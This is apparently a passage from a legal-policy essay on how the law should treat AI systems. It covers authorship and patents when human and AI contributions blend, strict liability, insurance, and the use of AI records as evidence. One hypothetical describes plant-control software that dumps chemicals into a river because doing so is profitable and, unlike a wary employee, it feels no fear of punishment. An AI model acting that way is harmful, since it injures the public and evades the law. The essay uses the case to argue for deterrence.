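These arguments assume that we can separate what the AI did from what the person did. Mukherjee and Chang (2026) argue in *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* that this is often impossible. Suppose an analyst asks an AI agent for a report on flood risk. The agent picks the sources and shifts the focus from the cost of flood walls to the ethics of moving people. The analyst likes this, asks for more and rewrites the introduction, and the agent adapts again. A log of what each of them wrote may not show where the main idea came from.

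Anirban Mukherjee and Hannah Chang propose "functional equivalence" for cases where reasonable record-keeping can't separate the human's contributions from the AI's. They argue that the law should then treat the contributions as equivalent when it decides who gets the rights and who bears the responsibility. Like Abbott, they would give the AI no rights of its own.

Under one proposal, copyright law would presume that the person who organized the work is its author, if that person kept records and certified that they had reviewed the result. Clear evidence that the AI had worked alone would defeat the presumption. For patents, the inventor would be whoever directed the process, checked the result and put the invention into practice, even if the AI had the crucial idea. A chemist who got a molecule from an AI could then have a valid patent, though the United States would have to change its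 law first.

For injuries, they suggest strict liability for developers in dangerous fields and wider liability for companies that deploy AI, with reductions for those that follow good practice. A no-fault fund, like the one that compensates Americans for vaccine injuries, could cover common but less serious harms.

Despite its name, functional equivalence would often treat AI and people differently. A company could be liable for an injury that an AI caused without anyone's carelessness, even if it would have owed nothing had a careful employee caused the same injury. Mukherjee and Chang defend this because a victim may be unable to trace the injury to anyone's decision. That is a fair argument when the cause is hard to trace, but it doesn't justify strict liability when the records show exactly what went wrong.

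The copyright rule also has an odd result. Mukherjee and Chang think the roles are still clear when someone uses an ordinary image generator, because the person writes prompts and the software makes pictures. Their presumption would therefore probably not help Jason Allen, who could say exactly what he had contributed to his prize-winning picture, but it could make the analyst, who can't say what she contributed, the presumed author of the whole report.

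They also suggest that statistical methods might eventually estimate how much of a work came from the person and how much from the AI. If those methods succeeded, fewer cases would depend on functional equivalence.

Abbott would probably object that Mukherjee and Chang's proposal lets people take credit for work they haven't done. In the interview, Abbott favors naming the AI as the author to prevent this, though the AI couldn't own anything. Mukherjee and Chang partly meet the objection by requiring patent applicants to disclose the AI's role, but the patent would still name a human as the inventor of something the AI came up with.

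### Four differences that might matter

Abbott's principle applies when an AI and a person do the same task, but they rarely do it in the same way. Balkin pointed out in 2015 that a company may replace workers with robots because robots don't join unions or need coffee breaks. Four differences come up often in arguments for special rules, and they don't all support the same kind of rule.

**Scale and copying** support a stricter rule when acts that do little or no harm one at a time, such as circling the block, add up to a larger harm. Balkin compares this kind of harm to pollution and calls it "algorithmic nuisance", meaning that someone uses computing power to shift the burdens of their activities onto other people. A large number of accidents doesn't by itself justify a stricter rule, because if 1,000 copies of a program each injure someone, the company already faces 1,000 claims. The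 stricter rule can often apply to everyone. If a city council doesn't want 50,000 objections from one resident, it can limit how many each resident may file, whether or not an AI wrote them.

Copying is also a strong reason not to give AI political rights, since anyone who could copy a voter could win an election. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson goes further in *Legal personality for artefacts breaks justice and democracy* (2026), where she argues that nothing people can manufacture and quickly replicate is a human's peer, and opposes legal personhood for any artifact.

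A smaller version of the problem affects patents, though Abbott isn't proposing personhood. If AI-generated inventions qualify, the company with the best AI might patent almost everything. Abbott replies that society would still get the inventions, perhaps including a cure for cancer, and that patents expire. This is convincing for a cure nobody else would have found, but much less so for something a competitor would have invented six months later.

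AI doesn't fear punishment, which supports a stricter rule for companies that use it, but mainly when they are likely to get away with breaking the law. An employee told to do something illegal may refuse for fear of prison or of losing a license. Abbott accepts that the threat of liability doesn't influence AI as it does people, so replacing the employee with AI removes one source of caution.

Suppose software that runs a waste plant can save $60,000 by dumping chemicals in a river, which would do $100,000 of damage. Regulators catch half of such cases. If the company has to pay only for the damage, it expects to pay $50,000, so dumping is profitable. A frightened employee might have stopped it anyway. When no employee is involved, the law could raise the penalty to $200,000, which brings the expected cost up to $100,000. If regulators caught every case, ordinary damages would be enough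 to deter dumping.

**An AI's lack of assets** supports a stricter rule about insurance but not a higher standard of care. The difference from people is also smaller than it seems, because a bus driver can't pay for a crash that injures 30 people either. The law therefore makes the driver's employer liable and usually requires insurance. The same solution works for a driverless bus, and Abbott suggests that autonomous vehicles might hold insurance policies themselves if that helped injured pedestrians.

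*Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) describes a related arrangement in ancient Rome. Enslaved people weren't legal persons, but some managed a fund called a *peculium* and did business with it. The master was liable for their deals up to the value of the fund, or for the full amount if he had ordered the deal. A similar limit for AI would let owners choose how little victims could recover, unless the law also set a minimum for the fund.

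**Records that people can inspect** justify treating AI and people differently only in the evidence used. Nobody can replay a driver's thoughts before a crash, but a company may be able to replay what its software detected and predicted. Mukherjee and Chang would use such records to find human fault. They would treat a system's goals as a stand-in for intention, its predictions for foresight, and its safety features for care, then trace each to the people who made the relevant choices. If the waste plant's software predicted that the chemicals would reach the river, and managers had told it to ignore such predictions, the records would be strong evidence against them. If nobody had seen the prediction or had any reason to look for it, treating it as the managers' own foresight would be close to Balkin's fallacy.

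One argument for strict liability is that victims can't prove carelessness when software causes the harm. Good records weaken that argument, but the company usually controls them and has little reason to keep any that could be used against it. Lawmakers who want courts to judge AI by the same standard of care as people may therefore have to require companies to keep their logs and give them to victims, a duty that ordinary drivers don't have.
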